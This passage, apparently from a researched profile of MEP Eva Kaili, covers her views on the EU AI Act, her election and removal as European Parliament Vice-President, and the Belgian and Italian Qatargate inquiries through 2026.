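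The duties for high-risk systems will take effect much later than she expected. In October 2021 she thought the law would take clearer shape by the end of 2022 and that companies would then have at most two years to comply. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with most high-risk duties due two years later. Before they could apply, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when it adopted supporting tools for companies, but MEPs' draft set fixed dates, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus*. The postponed duties include human oversight and checks for bias, which Kaili regarded as central protections.

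Her views were fairly typical of MEPs who worked on AI. In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) analysed 42 statements from two hearings that the special committee AIDA held in autumn 2021. The study does not quote Kaili, and her part in the committee's hearings is hard to trace, so the comparison is loose. Like her, MEPs from most groups worried about bias, distrusted automated decisions and wanted people to stay involved in them. Chiappetta also found that some MEPs overestimated the technology. Adriana Maldonado López, a member of Kaili's group, was confident that AI could correct its own biases, whereas Kaili thought people would have to monitor it.

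Kaili and four colleagues co-signed amendments to AIDA's final report in December 2021, as the European Parliament's *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021) shows. The Parliament adopted the report the following May by 495 votes to 34. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, called on the EU to set global standards for AI, which was one of Kaili's favourite themes.

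The largest addition to the Act since her amendments is a set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT. Companies that make the most powerful ones must now assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the risk of losing control over a model. Neither the Commission's 2021 draft nor Kaili's amendments had any such rules. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, nine days before her arrest. She does not appear to have made any notable public statement on AI since leaving the Parliament in 2024, so it is unknown whether the newer systems have changed her views.

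## How did she become Vice-President, and why was she removed?

Kaili became a Vice-President on 18 January 2022, when 454 of the 690 MEPs who voted supported her in the first round. Less than eleven months later, four days after her arrest, the Parliament voted 625 to 1 to remove her. Belgian prosecutors suspect her of involvement in a scheme in which Qatar and Morocco paid for influence in the Parliament. She and both governments deny it.

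### The vice-presidency

MEPs elect a President and fourteen Vice-Presidents twice in each five-year term. The political groups nominate candidates and usually agree how to share out the posts before the secret ballot. In January 2022, S&D won five of the fourteen Vice-Presidencies, and Kaili ranked fifth among all the Vice-Presidents. On the same day, MEPs elected Roberta Metsola, a Maltese conservative, as President.

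Vice-Presidents chair debates, stand in for the President and sit on the Bureau, which decides on the Parliament's budget, staff and buildings. Each is also responsible for certain subjects. Kaili's were the Parliament's digital innovation strategy, relations with business associations, the Middle East, and multilateral bodies such as the United Nations, the World Trade Organization and the OECD. She was also responsible for STOA, so she kept a place on the panel after giving up its chair. Her responsibility for the Middle East gave her an official reason to deal with Qatar's government.

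### From the Qatar speech to the arrest

On 21 November 2022, the day after the football World Cup opened in Qatar, the Parliament debated human rights in the country. Many members criticised Qatar's treatment of migrant workers. Kaili called the country "a frontrunner in labour rights" and complained that colleagues accused anyone who talked to the Qataris of corruption.

Part of her case was defensible. Qatar had introduced a minimum wage and let workers change jobs without their employer's permission, and the International Labour Organization had praised these reforms. Human rights groups replied that the government enforced the reforms poorly. Ten days after the debate, Kaili voted for a proposal to let citizens of Qatar and Kuwait visit the EU without a visa. She cast the vote in the civil liberties committee, although she was not a member of it. Politicians often support foreign governments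 without being paid for it, so the speech and the vote by themselves are weak evidence that she was paid.

On Friday 9 December Belgian police searched 16 homes. The people they detained included Antonio Panzeri, an Italian former MEP who had chaired the Parliament's human rights subcommittee and founded the campaign group Fight Impunity. They also detained Kaili's partner, Francesco Giorgi, a parliamentary assistant who had worked for Panzeri.

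The police had not planned to arrest Kaili, because MEPs have immunity unless they are caught in the act of committing an offence. But during the day police stopped her father outside a Brussels hotel with a suitcase full of cash. Michel Claise, the investigating judge, decided that this amounted to catching Kaili in the act, and went to her home with about a dozen officers to arrest her.

Police found about €150,000 in her flat and about €600,000 at Panzeri's home. The cash in the suitcase brought the total to roughly €1.5 million. The authorities released her father within days. They charged Kaili with corruption, money laundering and membership of a criminal organisation.

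PASOK and S&D both suspended her on the day of the arrest, and by the end of the year she belonged to neither. Nikos Androulakis, by then PASOK's leader, said she would never be a candidate for the party again and called her "a Trojan horse" of the governing conservatives, New Democracy. Relations had been poor for some time because Kaili had often taken positions close to the conservatives'. Rumours had also circulated in 2021 that she would run for the PASOK leadership.

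Metsola suspended Kaili's duties as Vice-President on 10 December. Two days later the Greek anti-money-laundering authority froze the assets of Kaili and her close relatives.

### The vote of 13 December

Kaili still held the office, but without its duties. The Parliament removed her under Rule 21 of its rules of procedure, which sets out two steps. First, the President and the leaders of the political groups must propose the removal on the ground of serious misconduct. The proposal needs three-fifths of the votes cast, from at least three groups. On the morning of 13 December, they agreed unanimously to propose her removal.

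Removal then required two-thirds of the votes cast in the full Parliament. The votes for removal also had to come from more than half of all MEPs, which meant at least 353 of the 705 seats. In total, 625 members voted for removal, one voted against and two abstained. Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so two-thirds of the 626 votes came to 418, and the result easily met both conditions.

MEPs removed Kaili for "serious misconduct", but this was a political decision, not a finding of guilt. In effect, they decided that someone charged with selling influence in the Parliament could not go on representing it. The rule does not require a conviction. MEPs had heard no witnesses, and Kaili could not speak in the chamber because she was in custody.

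The rule applies only to offices such as Vice-President. The Parliament cannot dismiss an elected member, so Kaili kept her seat. In January 2023 MEPs elected Marc Angel, a member of the S&D group from Luxembourg, to replace her as Vice-President.

### The accusation and her defence

Prosecutors believe that Qatar and Morocco bribed a network around Panzeri to influence the Parliament's decisions, and that Kaili was part of that network. Qatar's request for visa-free travel is a major part of the case, according to Euractiv's *Qatargate : la police belge interroge un ancien commissaire grec* (September 2026). The main public evidence against Kaili is the cash and what Panzeri told investigators.

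The cash is the harder of the two for her to explain, because she had given her father the suitcase. Her Greek lawyer said she knew nothing about the money until the day of the arrests. When the Financial Times asked about it, she said it was something to discuss with Giorgi, Panzeri and others, and that money is not illegal. According to Greek press reports, investigators found the fingerprints of Panzeri and Giorgi on the seized cash but not hers. This fits her claim that the money belonged to other people, though she could have moved a bag without touching the notes inside.

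Panzeri began cooperating with prosecutors in January 2023 after agreeing to a plea bargain with a one-year jail term, according to ANSA's *Qatargate* (2023). His statements are in a confidential case file, and press accounts of them come from leaks. The statements clearly implicate Kaili, since she and Giorgi have accused him of incriminating them while knowing they were innocent.

Panzeri's claims warrant caution, partly because he had a great deal to gain from cooperating. The week after his deal, an Italian court released his wife and daughter from house arrest because Belgium had dropped its request for their extradition. He also told investigators that Qatar had wanted to finance the campaign of Susanna Camusso, an Italian trade unionist, to lead the world's main trade union confederation. Prosecutors in Milan investigated her, but a judge closed the case at their request, according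 to Espansione TV's *Qatargate gip di Milano archivia indagini su Susanna Camusso* (2024). That does not show that Panzeri lied, but a court would want other evidence before convicting anyone on his word.

Giorgi's position has changed. He admitted a role in the scheme soon after his arrest, but later joined Kaili in accusing Panzeri of slander.

Kaili also argues that the Belgian authorities broke the law to build their case. Her lawyers say that Claise had no right to treat her as caught in the act, and that the authorities questioned her while she was in shock and without a reliable interpreter. She and her Belgian lawyer, Sven Mary, call the affair "Belgiangate". Their complaints became somewhat more credible in June 2023, when Claise withdrew from the case after it emerged that his son co-owned a company with the son of Marie Arena, a Belgian MEP whose name had come up in the inquiry.

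Kaili spent four months in prison, until 14 April 2023, and then wore an electronic tag under house arrest until 25 May. Her lawyers said the police had kept her for 16 hours in a cell with the light on and refused her a second blanket. A spokesperson for the prosecutors said they had heard nothing about this.

### Assistants' pay and the end of her term

The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, is also investigating Kaili in a separate case. It is examining whether, between 2014 and 2020, she took a share of four former assistants' salaries, and of expenses they claimed for invented trips and work they had not done. The sum is thought to be between €120,000 and €150,000. This case involves no foreign government, so the outcome of one inquiry would not settle the other.

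Prosecutors asked the Parliament to lift her immunity in December 2022, within a week of her arrest. Kaili challenged the request at the EU's General Court, which dismissed her case in January 2024 because the acts she objected to were not open to appeal (Baldari, 2024, *EU court dismisses Eva Kaili's appeal on parliamentary immunity lifting*). The judges did not consider whether the allegations were true. The Parliament lifted her immunity in February, which allowed the prosecutors to proceed against her.

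She had more success with a case about access to documents. She had asked the Parliament for records of how it handled other suspected irregularities in assistants' allowances, and it had refused. On 9 July 2025 the General Court ruled that the refusal was wrong, a decision that Eunews presented as a defeat for Metsola. The documents might help Kaili argue that the Parliament treated her more harshly than other members, but the court did not find that it had.

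In February 2024 Kaili announced that she would not stand in that year's European election. She had no party to run for, and Androulakis had already ruled out a return to PASOK. Her term ended on 16 July 2024.

### The Belgian inquiry up to December 2026

Nobody appears to have been sent to trial in Belgium. English-language reports can be confusing because they use "charged" and "indicted" loosely. In Belgium an investigating judge can charge a suspect while still gathering evidence, as Claise did with Kaili. A court decides only later whether the evidence justifies a trial. Brussels Signal, a news site, reported in December 2025 that the inquiry had produced no indictments, and Corriere della Sera still described it as stalled in October 2026.

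Much of the delay comes from a dispute about whether the investigation was lawful. In September 2023 Kaili's lawyers obtained a review of how investigators had collected the evidence. The Brussels Court of Appeal heard the parties in December 2025 and ruled on 20 February 2026 that the inquiry could continue.

The ruling went against Kaili on her main points. According to LaPresse, an Italian news agency citing the Belgian newspaper Le Soir, the judges found that nobody had violated her immunity or that of two other former MEPs, Marc Tarabella and Andrea Cozzolino. Belgium's intelligence service had carried out the first enquiries, but the judges said it had not targeted the three directly. They also found that prosecutors had suspected the three because they believed they had taken part in corruption, not because of their opinions, which EU law protects. The court also found that Claise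 had no conflict of interest.

The judges rejected most of the objections. LaPresse did not list the ones they accepted, but reported that the defendants could raise some points again if the case went to trial. Kaili can therefore still contest the evidence to some extent, but she can no longer easily claim that the whole inquiry was unlawful.

Her complaints about leaks have more support. Hugues Tasiaux was interim head of Belgium's anti-corruption police, which investigated the case, for eight years. Investigators searched his home and the agency's offices in February 2025, and he lost the post that spring. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that he has since been charged over claims that he leaked confidential information about Qatargate and other cases. The charge followed a complaint by a former MEP and her son. If Tasiaux did leak, he helped to turn public opinion against suspects before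 any trial. But that would not mean the evidence was invented, and it would not explain the money in Kaili's flat.

Meanwhile the inquiry has moved on to other people. In December 2025 the Parliament lifted the immunity of Alessandra Moretti, an Italian member of S&D, but refused to lift that of her colleague Elisabetta Gualmini. Moretti denies receiving anything from Qatar or Morocco.

The next prominent name was Dimitris Avramopoulos, a former EU commissioner for migration who now sits in the Greek parliament for New Democracy. He had been on the board of Fight Impunity and had exchanged text messages with Giorgi. In June, Euronews' *Belgium issues arrest warrant for ex-commissioner Avramopoulos* (2026) reported that Belgium had issued a warrant for his arrest. The Greek parliament lifted his immunity on 17 September, according to Euronews' *Greek parliament lifts Avramopoulos immunity*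 (2026). By then he had agreed to testify voluntarily, so Belgium cancelled the warrant.

Police questioned Avramopoulos over two days the following week. According to Euractiv's legal sources, police had summoned him as a suspect, but the investigating judge had yet to decide whether to treat him as a suspect, a witness or neither. Avramopoulos says his messages to Giorgi were only about Fight Impunity. He also says that he never lobbied for visa-free travel for Qatar, and that he signed a negative opinion on its request as commissioner.

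### What did the court in Milan close?

In October 2026, at a conference held by the Italian newspaper Il Dubbio, Kaili said that an independent court in Milan had examined "the same evidence" after four years and closed the case. She argued that the affair was looking less like a political scandal and more like a judicial one. The Greek news site Newpost reported her remarks on 21 October.

A Milan judge had just closed a case that was much narrower than the Belgian one. It concerned Equality Consultancy, a small company near Milan that was linked to Panzeri and closed in 2021. Belgian investigators suspected that Panzeri had used it to bring bribes from Qatar and Morocco back to Italy. The judge, Angela Minerva, ended the money-laundering inquiry for lack of evidence at the prosecutors' request, according to a Corriere della Sera report excerpted in Zazoom's *Qatargate e riciclaggio archiviata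 l' inchiesta su Equality a Milano* (2026). Her decision did not address whether Kaili had taken bribes.

The Milan prosecutors also did not have the same evidence as the Belgians. According to Brussels Signal, one of their reasons for wanting to close the case was that Belgium had sent them too little. In their own investigation, they found no proof that the payments to the company, about €275,000 in total, were illegal. Panzeri and Giorgi said the payments were legitimate, and the Turkish authorities did not answer questions about money from Turkey.

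The decision still helps the defence a little, because it weakens the Belgian theory about one route the money took. Belgian prosecutors have so far failed to convince Italian courts of this part of their case. Italian police had arrested Monica Bellini, the accountant who managed the company, on a Belgian warrant in January 2023, but a Milan appeal court refused that May to hand her over. The judges called the accusations "vague" and said that Belgium had met their requests for details with "persistent silence", according to ANSA (2023). But the case against Kaili also depends on cash that police found in Brussels, which the Milan decision did not cover.

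Kaili also pointed to the people who had left the Belgian inquiry, including Claise and the head of the anti-corruption police. She said that when the architect of a building leaves, you obviously abandon it too. But the Court of Appeal had considered her complaints about Claise eight months earlier and let the inquiry continue.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Qatargate, Kaili and Giorgi report Panzeri to the Milan Prosecutor's Office* reported that Kaili and Giorgi had accused Panzeri of slander and given evidence to prosecutors in Milan. The prosecutors opened a case in October 2025 but closed it in July 2026. According to Zazoom's *Qatargate la procura di Milano archivia la querela di Kaili e Giorgi* (2026), they reasoned that the Italian justice system could not assess the acts of another EU country's courts, and suggested that the couple turn to the European Court of Human Rights. The closure left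 open whether Panzeri had told the truth about Kaili.
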